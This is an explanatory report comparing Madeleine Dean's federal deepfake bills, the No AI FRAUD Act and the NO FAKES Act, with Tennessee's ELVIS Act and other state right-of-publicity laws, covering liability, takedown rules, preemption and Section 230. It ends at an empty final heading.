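# Madeleine Dean's Federal Deepfake Bills and State Laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act

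## What Dean's bills and the ELVIS Act each protect

Madeleine Dean, a Democrat and a lawyer by training, won Pennsylvania's fourth congressional district in 2018. She serves on the House Appropriations and Foreign Affairs committees, according to her office. Since January 2024 she has co-led four House bills that would give every person a federal right over AI-made copies of their voice and face.

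The four bills respond to deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show people saying or doing things they did not. None had become law by early December 2026. Most states already protect voice and likeness in some form, and in 2024 Tennessee rewrote its statute to address AI through the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act.

### The right of publicity

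Dean's bills and the ELVIS Act are based on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the use, usually commercial, of one's name, voice or likeness. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024) gives the example of a manufacturer that puts a famous athlete in a television commercial without her permission. She can sue, and a court can award her damages and order the manufacturer to stop showing the commercial.

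This is state law because Congress has never passed a comprehensive federal version. State courts and legislatures created the right, in some states as an offshoot of the right of privacy. Federal law covers only some cases. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, allows a suit for false endorsement when an advertiser misleads consumers into thinking a person recommends a product, as an AI-made Tom Hanks appeared to do for a dental plan in 2023. Copyright protects songs and recordings but does not stop anyone from imitating a voice. When YouTube removed "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with an AI imitation of the rapper Drake, the alleged copyright violation was a sample from another recording, not the imitation.

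States differ in what they protect. Some let anybody sue, while others allow only people whose identity has commercial value, mostly celebrities. Some laws cover only advertising, and others cover any use that profits the user, such as a video game character based on a real person. The Congressional Research Service notes that states also differ on whether the law covers imitations of an artist's voice or only the actual voice, which matters a great deal when software can produce the imitation. Rights after death vary most. They last 20 years in Virginia, 70 in California and 100 in Oklahoma, may last indefinitely in Tennessee, and do not exist in some states.

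Sources differ on how many states recognize the right. The Congressional Research Service cited a study that found 35 as of 2020, while the law-firm blog Byte Back wrote in 2026 that all 50 states and the District of Columbia recognize some form of it.

If Congress creates a federal right, it can choose how far that right preempts, or displaces, these state laws. A federal floor sets a national minimum of protection that states may exceed. Full preemption replaces state law on the same matter with a single national rule, whether the state law is weaker or stronger. For example, a federal floor of 10 years of protection after death would help heirs in states that now give them nothing and would leave Oklahoma's 100 years in place, but full preemption at 10 years would shorten Oklahoma's protection by 90 years. The preemption clauses in Dean's bills changed between the first bill and the later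 ones.

### Dean's four bills

The first bill was the No AI FRAUD Act, H.R. 6943. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, introduced it on January 10, 2024 with Dean as her first-named co-sponsor, and the two have kept those roles on every bill since. In the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Salazar Introduces the No AI Fraud Act* (2024), Dean's stated concern extended beyond performers to preventing the use of AI for "harassment, bullying, or abuse."

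U.S. Congress' *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024) would have given every individual an intellectual property right in their own likeness and voice. It defined a "digital depiction" broadly, as any replica, imitation or approximation of a person's likeness created or altered even partly with digital technology, whether or not it was realistic. The bill did not list protected uses such as news or parody. It left courts to weigh the public's interest in a use against the owner's property interest, case by case, and it excused anyone whose use caused only negligible harm. The provider of a cloning service would have owed at least $50,000 per violation, and the publisher of an unauthorized replica at least $5,000. The bill died in the House Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024).

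Dean and Salazar then took up the House side of a different bill, the NO FAKES Act, which had begun as a discussion draft in 2023. Its Senate leads are Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, together with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. The House has received it three times:

- **September 12, 2024:** H.R. 9551, or U.S. Congress' *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2024* (2024), the long title that gives NO FAKES its name.
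- **April 9, 2025:** H.R. 2794, with S. 1367 as its Senate companion, according to Akin's *Lawmakers Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (2025).
- **May 20, 2026:** H.R. 8915, with S. 4591 as its Senate companion.

The 2026 version addresses two complaints about earlier versions. According to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, earlier drafts required platforms to remove replicas on request but gave whoever posted them no formal way to object. The new bill adds one and exempts nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 with amendments in June 2026, but the full Senate has not passed it. The comparison with Tennessee below uses the committee's amended text.

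### The ELVIS Act

Tennessee's interest in the subject goes back to a case over pewter statuettes of Elvis Presley, which Fowler and Fowler recount in *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections*. The statuettes were sold without permission from the company that held the exclusive license. A federal trial court held that Presley's right of publicity had passed to his estate. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, reversed. Its judges asked how long such a property right would last and whether the state could tax it, and they compared it with the right to sue for defamation, which ends at death.

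The state legislature disagreed and passed the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984, which made the right inheritable. The statute covered name, photograph and likeness but not voice, even though the law came about because of a singer. Federal courts also limited it to advertising and promotion, excluding performances, sports broadcasts and creative works.

Governor Bill Lee signed the ELVIS Act, which amends the 1984 law, on March 21, 2024, and it took effect on July 1. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) adds "voice" to the list of things a person owns. It defines a voice as a sound that listeners can readily identify with a particular individual, whether it contains the actual voice or a simulation. The act doesn't mention artificial intelligence by name, and its definition may cover a skilled human impressionist as well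 as a voice clone.

A person can now incur liability in three ways. The first, carried over from the earlier law, is knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness to advertise, sell or raise funds without consent. The second is new and much wider. It covers anyone who publishes, performs, distributes or otherwise makes available a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize the use, even if no advertisement or sale is involved. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee*, a legal guide to the state's law, calls this a significant expansion, apparently limited only by the First Amendment. The definition of voice has no commercial limit, but the statute still defines "likeness" as the use of a person's image for commercial purposes, so a defendant in a case about pictures could argue that the new provision covers only commercial uses of them.

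The third route covers anyone who distributes an algorithm, software or other technology whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize it. An app built to sing like one named star is clearly covered, but a general voice model that can imitate thousands of people, including that star, probably is not, since imitating that one person is hardly its primary purpose.

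The Tennessee General Assembly also gave record labels a right to sue. A company with an exclusive contract for an artist's services, or an exclusive license to distribute the artist's recordings, may sue even if it does not own the artist's publicity rights. The artist can also still sue.

The ELVIS Act's fair use exceptions apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment." They cover news, public affairs and sports coverage, as well as comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. They also cover fleeting or incidental uses, advertisements for any of these, and portrayals of a person as themselves in an audiovisual work, unless the maker intends to create, and does create, the false impression of an authentic recording. Because of the First Amendment condition, the exceptions give a documentary maker little protection that the Constitution did not already provide.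 The 1984 law had exempted news coverage without this condition, so the 2024 amendment reduced publishers' protection on this point.

The consolidated statute in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) provides for injunctions, actual damages and the violator's profits. Courts can order the seizure and destruction of infringing material. Members of the armed forces can recover triple damages and attorney fees. Unauthorized use is also a Class A misdemeanor. The statute sets no minimum award, so a private person whose cloned voice earned nobody any money may win a case but collect little.

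### How the 2026 NO FAKES Act compares

| | ELVIS Act (in force) | NO FAKES Act of 2026 (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, real or simulated | Digital replicas of voice or visual likeness |
| Who may sue | The individual, heirs, the artist's label | The same, plus a minor's parent or guardian |
| Test for tools | Primary purpose or function is producing a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness | Designed or marketed for unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, or of little other commercial use |
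| Platforms | No takedown procedure | Notice and takedown, with a safe harbor |
| After death | 10 years, then until two years of non-use | 10 years, renewable in 5-year terms up to 70 |
| Money | Actual damages plus profits | Actual damages plus profits, or a fixed sum if greater |
| Criminal penalty | Yes | No |

The federal bill is narrower. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. Either the person never gave the performance, or someone materially altered the fundamental character of a performance the person did give. The definition does not cover remixing, sampling or remastering authorized by the copyright holder. It also does not cover names, genuine photographs, crude cartoons or human impressionists.

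Dean's bill imposes liability for making a replica available to the public. The Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean's *Dean, Salazar Reintroduce Bill to Protect Americans from AI Deepfakes* describes the bill as a way to act against those who "create, post, or profit from" unauthorized copies, but the bill's text does not cover a person who makes a replica and keeps it private. Individuals and ordinary companies are liable only if they know that the use is unauthorized or willfully avoid knowing. Labeling a replica as AI-made is not a defense.

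Tennessee's right is freely assignable, so a young singer can sign it away permanently. The federal bill would protect people from this by barring them from selling the right during their lifetime. They could still license it for up to 10 years at a time, through a written agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's license could last no more than five years, would need court approval, and would end when the minor turned 18. These rules would not apply where a collective bargaining agreement already covers digital replicas.

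Under the bill, a toolmaker would be liable if it designed a product primarily to produce unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, if the product has only limited commercially significant use otherwise, or if the toolmaker markets it for producing such replicas. Tennessee has no equivalent of the marketing test, which could cover a general-purpose voice model whose seller advertises that it can clone a particular star. A toolmaker that meets none of these conditions would not be liable, even when a customer uses the product to make and post an illegal replica.

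Most of the bill's text covers platforms, which the ELVIS Act barely addresses. A site built around user uploads would register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. To complain, the person depicted or their representative sends a signed notice that identifies the material and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and that no exclusion applies. The platform must then remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. It must also remove later uploads that match the clip's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. The uploader may respond with a counter-notice that is sworn under penalty of perjury, has a notarized signature, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may restore the material after waiting at least 14 days, but must remove it again if the complainant sues.

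This is a heavy burden for someone who posted a parody. The complainant can have the clip removed without a notary or a lawsuit, and the platform does not have to restore it. The bill's main check on abuse is a penalty of $25,000, or actual damages and legal costs if greater, for knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice. Sending a notice without first considering the exclusions in good faith counts as such a misrepresentation.

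The exclusions resemble Tennessee's and cover news, documentary and biographical portrayal, commentary, satire, parody and negligible uses. They are stronger than Tennessee's because most of them do not depend on a separate First Amendment ruling. None applies to sexually explicit replicas. The committee also added a defense for purely coincidental resemblance to someone who is not publicly known or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value. This would protect a studio whose invented character happens to look like a stranger.

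A private person would gain most from the fixed damages. An individual who posts an unauthorized replica would owe at least $5,000 per work. The minimum would be $25,000 per work for a company that is not an online service, and for a platform that has made a good-faith effort to comply. A platform that has made no such effort would owe $5,000 for every display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. A platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. Courts could add punitive damages for willful violations, and a winning plaintiff would recover attorney fees.

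Platforms can probably be sued under both the bill and Tennessee's statute despite Section 230 of the Communications Act, the federal law that shields websites from most suits over what their users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, and the bill's text expressly places it within that exception. Tennessee's statute has no such provision, but Right of Publicity Roadmap reports that federal courts have assumed it qualifies.

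Tennessee law and the federal bill each give heirs 10 years of rights after a person's death. In Tennessee the right then continues until two years pass without commercial use. Since 2024 a recording still on sale counts as use, so the heirs of a popular singer could keep the right indefinitely. A 2026 proposal to lengthen the initial period from 10 years to 100 failed that April, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB2655* (2026). Under the federal bill, heirs would have to show recent authorized use and file for renewal with the Copyright Office every five years. Reaching the 70-year limit would take 12 renewals. Heirs of people already dead for 10 years or more could register late if the voice or likeness is still in use. Presley died in August 1977, so his estate's federal right would end in 2047 at the latest.

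### Other state laws on digital replicas

California enacted two statutes in 2024, both in effect since January 1, 2025. AB 2602 makes a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a producer use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, gives no reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and binds a performer who had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. AB 1836 lets the heirs of a deceased personality recover at least $10,000 from anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of that person in an audiovisual work or sound recording without the heirs' consent.

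Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act in 2024 through HB 4875, which also took effect on January 1, 2025. The amendment forbids knowingly distributing a recording or audiovisual work that contains an unauthorized digital replica. Unlike AB 1836, it protects living people, which makes it more like the ELVIS Act and Dean's bills.

A 2020 New York law restricts the use of digital replicas of deceased performers in scripted productions and musical performances for 40 years after death. A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when an ad includes a "synthetic performer." Byte Back explains that the term means a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognizable as any real one. This second law does not give people a right over their own likeness.

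Byte Back also lists Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington among the states with laws on AI-generated replicas. Some of the laws on its list mainly protect performers, celebrities or the dead, and others protect any identifiable person.

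## Which state laws the bills would displace

Dean's first bill would have left all of these state laws in place. The three NO FAKES bills would displace some state claims over digital replicas in songs, films and similar works, but would keep most claims that existed on January 2, 2025. Under the 2026 version, the ELVIS Act and the 2024 California and Illinois statutes would very probably survive. A state that passed its first replica law in 2026 could lose much of it.

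### How the clause developed

Under subsection (g) of the No AI FRAUD Act, headed "No Preemption," nothing in the bill would "limit any rights an individual may have under any other law" against unauthorized use of a name, voice or likeness. The bill would thus have set a federal minimum level of protection. A Tennessee singer could have sued under the federal act, the ELVIS Act or both, and any state could have passed a stronger law later. The subsection protected only plaintiffs, so a filmmaker whose documentary was lawful under state law would still have had to defend it under the federal act.

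The NO FAKES Act, by contrast, displaces a category of state claims and then lists exceptions in a saving clause, the part of a federal statute that identifies the state laws it leaves in force. The wording discussed here comes from the Senate bills, and Dean's House bills are their companions.

| | No AI FRAUD Act | NO FAKES Act of 2024 | NO FAKES Acts of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Displaces nothing | Displaces state claims that protect voice and likeness in connection with a digital replica in an expressive work | Same as 2024 |
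| Other state claims regarding a digital replica | Survive | Survive if they existed on January 2, 2025 | Same as 2024 |
| Statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas | Survive | Survive, whatever their date | Same as 2024 |
| Claims over tools that can make replicas | Survive | Survive, whatever their date | Survive if they existed on January 2, 2025 |

The only substantive change concerns state claims over products that make replicas. U.S. Congress' text of the 2024 Senate bill preserved all such claims, whether existing or new. U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2025* (2025) preserved only those that existed on January 2, 2025. It was also the first NO FAKES bill to make toolmakers directly liable, as the No AI FRAUD Act would have done. The drafters probably limited state claims because the bill now had its own rule for tools,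 which gave them a reason to stop states from adding more. The 2026 bill repeats the 2025 clause, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's amendment only replaced "this Act" with "this section."

The cut-off date has been January 2, 2025 since senators introduced the first version of the bill on July 31, 2024, when state legislatures still had five months to act. By the time senators introduced the current version in May 2026, the date had passed more than 16 months earlier, so the bill would now displace claims under laws that states have already passed.

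The drafters seem to have chosen the date to include laws that took effect on January 1, 2025, as the California and Illinois statutes did. The sponsors' *NO FAKES Act of 2024 Section-by-Section* (2024) repeats the date without giving a reason. The date was already in the Senate text when California's governor signed that state's two bills in September 2024, so the drafters could not have known that those bills would become law. They may have had in mind that many state laws take effect on January 1. The date also avoids a dispute over whether a law is "in existence" when a governor signs it or when it takes effect, because the California and Illinois statutes meet both tests.

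### What the 2026 clause covers

Subsection (g) of the U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* displaces a state claim only if the claim meets several conditions.

To be displaced, a state claim must be a cause of action, meaning a legal ground for suing. A criminal penalty such as Tennessee's misdemeanor is not a cause of action, so the clause would not stop states from prosecuting people who misuse replicas, even under new laws. The claim must also protect a person's voice and visual likeness, which leaves out claims over names. It must arise in connection with a digital replica, which the bill defines as computer-generated and highly realistic, and the replica must be "in an expressive work."

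The bill does not define "expressive work." Songs, films, television dramas and video games clearly qualify. Advertising probably does not, since courts usually treat it as commercial speech and give it less First Amendment protection. If so, state claims over a fake celebrity endorsement would survive no matter when the state law was passed. A cloned voice in a scam phone call is probably not an expressive work either. A comedy sketch an influencer makes for a sponsor is both entertainment and advertising, so a court could decide either way.

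A claim that meets all these conditions still survives if it fits an exception. The broadest exception covers causes of action "regarding a digital replica" that existed on January 2, 2025, under either statute or common law (judge-made law). Another covers statutes "specifically regulating" replicas that are sexually explicit or election-related. This exception has no cut-off date, so states could keep passing them, but it does not cover common law.

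The exception for tools is harder to interpret. It preserves claims that existed on January 2, 2025 against distributors of products capable of producing replicas. A voice-cloning app is not a song or a film, so a claim against its maker may not meet the conditions for displacement. But then the exception would have no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. A court could therefore conclude that Congress meant to displace later state laws on tools, so a state that copied Tennessee's tool provision in 2027 could not be confident that its provision would stand.

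The federal bill's exclusions and safe harbors would not protect defendants against the state claims it leaves in place. A video platform that promptly removes a cloned song after a notice would have a safe harbor from the federal claim, but the singer could still try to sue it under the ELVIS Act. A satirist who fits the federal exclusion for satire would still need a defense under Tennessee law.

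### Six cases

Suppose someone releases an AI-made song that clones a living Nashville singer's voice, and the singer sues under the ELVIS Act. The bill would otherwise displace this claim, because the song is an expressive work and the voice is a digital replica. But the ELVIS Act took effect six months before the cut-off date, so the exception for existing law preserves the claim. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes without qualification that the bill would not preempt the ELVIS Act, while Byte Back says the act would likely survive. The singer could bring the state and federal claims together and rely on the federal one for its minimum damages.

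The result changes if the singer lives in a state that passed its first replica law in 2026. The bill would displace her claim under that law because the claim did not exist on January 2, 2025. She could still sue under the federal act, and perhaps under older common law if her state's courts already protected voices, but she would lose any part of the 2026 law that was stronger than the federal bill. For example, if the state law let families sue over lifelike replicas in documentaries, the bill would displace that claim, and the federal exclusion for documentaries would usually leave the family with no claim.

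She would have another problem if the song came out before the bill became law, because federal liability would apply only to conduct after enactment. The preemption clause does not address lawsuits over earlier conduct. If it displaced her state claim, she could be left with no claim at all, so a court would have good reason to let the state case continue.

A candidate could sue under a state's election deepfake statute no matter when the legislature passed it. The main uncertainty is what counts as "election-related," a term the bill does not define. A fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime plainly qualifies if it appears a week before the vote, but a fake video of a senator who is not up for election for another four years may not. The exception only keeps this bill from displacing the state statute, and a court could still strike the statute down under the First Amendment.

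New York's disclosure law for synthetic performers in advertisements almost certainly does not meet the conditions for displacement. A digital replica must be readily identifiable as a particular person, and New York's synthetic performers by definition are not. The law also applies to advertisements and gives nobody a right over their likeness. Byte Back calls the law's survival "a closer question," partly because it dates from December 2025, 11 months after the cut-off, but the date matters only if the law meets the conditions for displacement.

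A truck maker might hire an impressionist to sing like a country star in a commercial. The voice would not be a digital replica because no computer generated it, so the clause would not affect the star's claim under the ELVIS Act or a future state law. If an engineer used AI to turn the recording into a close copy of the star's voice, the result would probably be a digital replica. The ELVIS Act claim would still survive because the act is existing law. A claim under a newer state law would survive only if the court decided that a commercial is not an expressive work.

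The bills' effect is least certain for an old publicity statute that a legislature amends in 2026. Jennifer Rothman, a right of publicity scholar, raised this problem with the 2025 text in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* (2025), and the 2026 text does not solve it. If the old statute already covered computer-made imitations and the amendment only adds the words "digital replica," a plaintiff can argue that the claim existed all along.

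An amendment that creates new rights is harder to save. Suppose the failed Tennessee proposal for an initial 100 years of protection after death had passed in 2026, and a singer's heirs, who had never used her voice commercially, sued over an AI song 50 years after her death. They would be relying on a right that did not exist on January 2, 2025, so a court might save the original statute but not the extension.

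### Rothman's other objections

Rothman also objects to the phrase "regarding a digital replica," which appears in both the 2025 and 2026 texts. Many state laws cover digital replicas without mentioning them. Rothman's examples include intimate-image statutes and privacy and publicity law, much of which is older than generative AI. The exception for existing law could save either only laws written specifically for digital replicas or any law that a person can use against one.

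Under the narrow reading, a state with only a decades-old publicity law would lose its claims over AI-made songs and films. Even the ELVIS Act might be in doubt, because it covers a "simulation" of a voice and does not use the term "digital replica." Under the broad reading, nearly all existing publicity law would survive, and the bill would mainly prevent states from creating new claims.

The text better supports the broad reading. The exception for sexually explicit and election-related replicas is limited to statutes "specifically regulating" them, and the drafters could have used the same words for existing law if they had wanted the same limit. They also preserved existing common law. Common-law publicity and privacy claims are general, and few courts, if any, had announced a common-law rule specifically for digital replicas by January 2025, so the narrow reading would leave that part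 of the exception with almost nothing to preserve. Still, Congress could remove the doubt by preserving any existing law that "applies to" a digital replica.

The cut-off date is also hard to apply to common-law rights that courts first recognize after it. Suppose a state supreme court rules for the first time in 2027 that the state's common law protects people against voice cloning. As Rothman explains, courts usually reason that such a right always existed but no one had yet recognized it, or that it developed naturally from older common law. A federal judge who accepted either explanation could find that the claim was "in existence" in January 2025. The cut-off would then still bind state legislatures but do little to restrain state courts. A judge could instead require an actual court decision from before the date. The 2026 text does not clearly support either approach.

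Rothman also asks whether the exception for sexually explicit replicas would cover a state's general law on intimate images or only a law aimed at digital ones. The word "specifically" suggests that a general law would not qualify, although an older one might survive under the exception for existing law. The exception for sexually explicit replicas borrows its definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal criminal law. That definition covers real or simulated sex acts and lascivious exhibition of the genitals, anus or pubic area, but not bare breasts. A state claim over a fake topless picture might therefore fall outside this exception.

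Her last objections are constitutional. She argues that the clause may be open to challenge because it exempts some subjects, such as elections, and not others. She also thinks it treats states unequally, because California and Tennessee, which legislated early, would keep more authority than states that took longer to decide. How strong the second objection is depends on how courts read "regarding a digital replica." Under the narrow reading, the early states would keep claims over AI songs that other states would lose. Under the broad reading, every state would keep its old law, and the inequality would be limited to newer claims.

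### How the sponsors describe the clause

*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor, lists "Preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among the bill's effects. The same line appears in her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, issued after the June committee vote. This description is broader than the bill's text, which would allow future state statutes on election-related and sexually explicit replicas, future criminal penalties, and probably future laws on replicas in advertisements.

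The clause also displaces claims that states have created since January 2, 2025, so the summary understates its effect by referring to "future" laws, which a reader would take to mean laws passed after the federal bill. The 2025 summary in *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn, and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, from the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, went further and said the bill would "largely preempt" state laws. The May 2026 summary from the Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean does not mention preemption.

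### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal deepfake law that President Trump signed in May 2025, does not expressly displace state law. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Salazar led the House version, and Dean co-sponsored it. The NO FAKES Act would also leave room for state law on this subject, since its exception for sexually explicit replicas would let states keep passing statutes.

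Rothman warned in 2025 that the NO FAKES Act could undo some of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's protection. If a person signed a broad license for digital replicas, or an agent signed one without the person's knowledge, a company could claim that an explicit replica was authorized. The committee's 2026 amendment partly addresses this by requiring living adults to sign for themselves, whereas the bill as introduced accepted an agent's signature. A representative could still sign for a minor with a court's approval. The amended bill also still requires only a "reasonably specific" description of the intended uses, a standard Rothman considers too vague to stop an adult from unknowingly licensing explicit replicas.

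## The case for one national rule and the case for leaving states free

Film studios, record companies, performers and civil-liberties groups disagree about how much state law a federal bill should displace, and some oppose creating the new federal right at all. The studios want less preemption than the term "full preemption" implies. One free-speech critic of the bill wants it to displace more state law than its sponsors have proposed.

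### The four positions

In *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis*, Sheffner (2024) argued for a single national rule on behalf of the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group. Its members release films in all 50 states, about half of which had publicity statutes in 2024. Nearly all the others recognized similar rights through court decisions. New York, Louisiana and Tennessee had also passed laws on digital replicas in expressive works, which no court had yet interpreted. Producers want to know which portrayals are lawful before they spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a film. Sheffner feared that uncertainty would discourage films like *Forrest Gump*, which used replicas of real people without needing their consent. The association therefore wanted a federal right to override all state law on replicas in expressive works, but it saw no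 need to change state law on advertisements and merchandise.

Dean argues for giving everyone protection rather than for making the law uniform. In *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, 2026), she says the bill would give every person a "clear, federal right" to control replicas of their own voice and likeness. She made a similar case at a February 2024 hearing in Los Angeles, noting that people had viewed one fake image of Taylor Swift 47 million times before its removal (House Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2024). Congress could create this right without displacing any state law, and her first bill would have done so.

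The later compromise keeps most older state claims and blocks many newer ones, which suits the record companies. Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music, told senators in April 2024 that fighting unauthorized clones state by state was "untenable." According to Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, he endorsed both Dean's first bill and the ELVIS Act at the same hearing. A label has good reason to want both a nationwide federal claim and the Tennessee law, which lets it sue on an artist's behalf.

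The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress, prefers a federal floor that states could exceed. It received about 1,000 comments on digital replicas and related questions, more than 90% of them from individuals. Most commenters wanted a new federal law but agreed less on how it should relate to state law, according to the office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1*, published in July 2024. The office found an "urgent need" for a nationwide remedy but recommended against full preemption because states already had well-established rights of publicity and privacy. It recommended that federal law provide "a floor of consistent protection nationwide," as quoted in The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*.

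The Copyright Office had already called for a general federal right of publicity in 2019 because state laws varied, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas*. In the 2026 law-review note *Preserving What's Real*, Moyer also argues for a federal floor, reasoning that AI crosses state lines and everyone needs at least minimal protection.

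SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, supported the ELVIS Act but is not firmly committed to a federal law that serves only as a floor. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*, Crabtree-Ireland (2024), the union's chief negotiator, wrote that decades of state publicity law had created "a workable foundation." But he was also "comfortable" with a federal act that preempted conflicting state laws on replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings. He did not define "conflicting." A studio can often obey both a stronger state law and a weaker federal one, so the two do not necessarily conflict, and his answer could mean much less preemption than Sheffner wanted.

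The union has since backed the compromise. When senators reintroduced the bill in April 2025, Animation Magazine noted that it would preserve state protections such as the ELVIS Act. SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, Bennett (2026), stressed in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* that the bill would create the first federal intellectual property right in identity.

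Other groups reject the bill's new right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that Congress should target the privacy harms of AI replicas. Writing for the foundation in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) says the bill would instead create "another layer of internet censorship." The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, also opposes the bill. Stronger preemption would probably not satisfy critics who object to the right itself.

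Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2024) that the discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act was too broad to survive a First Amendment challenge. She wanted several narrower rights instead, and she asked Congress to displace similar state laws.

### Do differences between states leave victims without a remedy?

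At the Los Angeles hearing, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored Dean's first bill, suggested to Rothman that some artists had to enforce their rights "State by State by State." Rothman disagreed, saying that a person who wins in California collects damages there and need not sue again in every other state. She thought Tom Hanks, Drake and the New Jersey teenagers whose images appeared in fake pornography all had claims likely to succeed under existing state law. The main obstacle she saw was that some states protect only their own residents, which could be a problem for Drake, who is Canadian.

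Rothman's answer is convincing for celebrities, who can hire lawyers and whose identities have obvious commercial value. It is weaker for private people because, as Senator Coons argued at the April 2024 hearing, many state laws leave them without a remedy. Even someone with a valid claim may be unable to find the anonymous person who posted the fake. The platform is then the only realistic defendant, and whether a victim can sue it depends partly on where the case is heard.

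The uncertainty comes from Section 230, which shields websites from liability but makes an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property." Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes state law.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property law applies only to federal law. *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* (2021), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains the court's reasoning that websites would otherwise face many different state laws that they could not manage. Under this reading, Section 230 protects a platform from a state publicity claim over a user's post.

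The Third Circuit, which covers Dean's Pennsylvania, took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television host, sued after a photo taken of her in a convenience store without her knowledge appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The majority held that a state law can also be a "law pertaining to intellectual property," noting that Congress had specified federal or state law elsewhere in Section 230 when it wanted to. Facebook warned of legal disarray, but the court noted that other courts had applied the exception to state claims more than a decade earlier and that Facebook offered no evidence of disarray. SAG-AFTRA filed a brief supporting Hepp, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed one supporting the platforms.

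The court split 2 to 1, and the majority decided only Hepp's claim under Pennsylvania's statute, leaving open her claim under the state's common law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Section 230 Does Not Bar Right of Publicity Claim* (2021). Hepp had also sued Reddit and the image site Imgur, but the court dismissed those claims because the companies' business in Pennsylvania had too little to do with the misuse of her photograph.

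A plaintiff in Hepp's position could still sue a platform in its home state. Many technology companies are headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware, and a plaintiff can generally sue them in either state. Delaware is in the Third Circuit, so the choice of state could decide whether Section 230 blocks the claim. However, a platform's terms of service may require users to sue in California. A good lawyer may be able to navigate these rules, but without one, a teenage victim's parents may never learn that they could choose where to sue.

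The disagreement also affects what platforms do before anyone sues. Rothman told the House subcommittee that nothing happened when she reported someone impersonating her online, but when she reported that the impersonator was using her copyrighted picture, it came down immediately. Copyright is federal law, so Section 230 doesn't shield platforms from copyright claims anywhere in the country.

The NO FAKES Act would place its new right within Section 230's exception for intellectual property laws. Because the right is federal, victims could sue platforms even in the Ninth Circuit, which limits the exception to federal law. Courts would remain split over state claims. Federal courts in California would block a singer's ELVIS Act suit against a platform, while those in Pennsylvania might allow it.

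Congress could close this gap by adding the words "federal or state" to Section 230's exception, without creating a new right, and the Supreme Court could close it by ruling for one side. Neither step would help people in states that protect only commercially valuable identities. Lawmakers could measure the wider problem by counting how many victims lost their cases because of Section 230, residency rules or a lack of commercial value, but neither Moran nor Rothman offered such a count. Sheffner knew of no claims under New York's or Louisiana's replica provisions as of May 2024, which could mean that few people needed those laws or that few victims could use them.

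### Would the bill simplify the law or add a layer?

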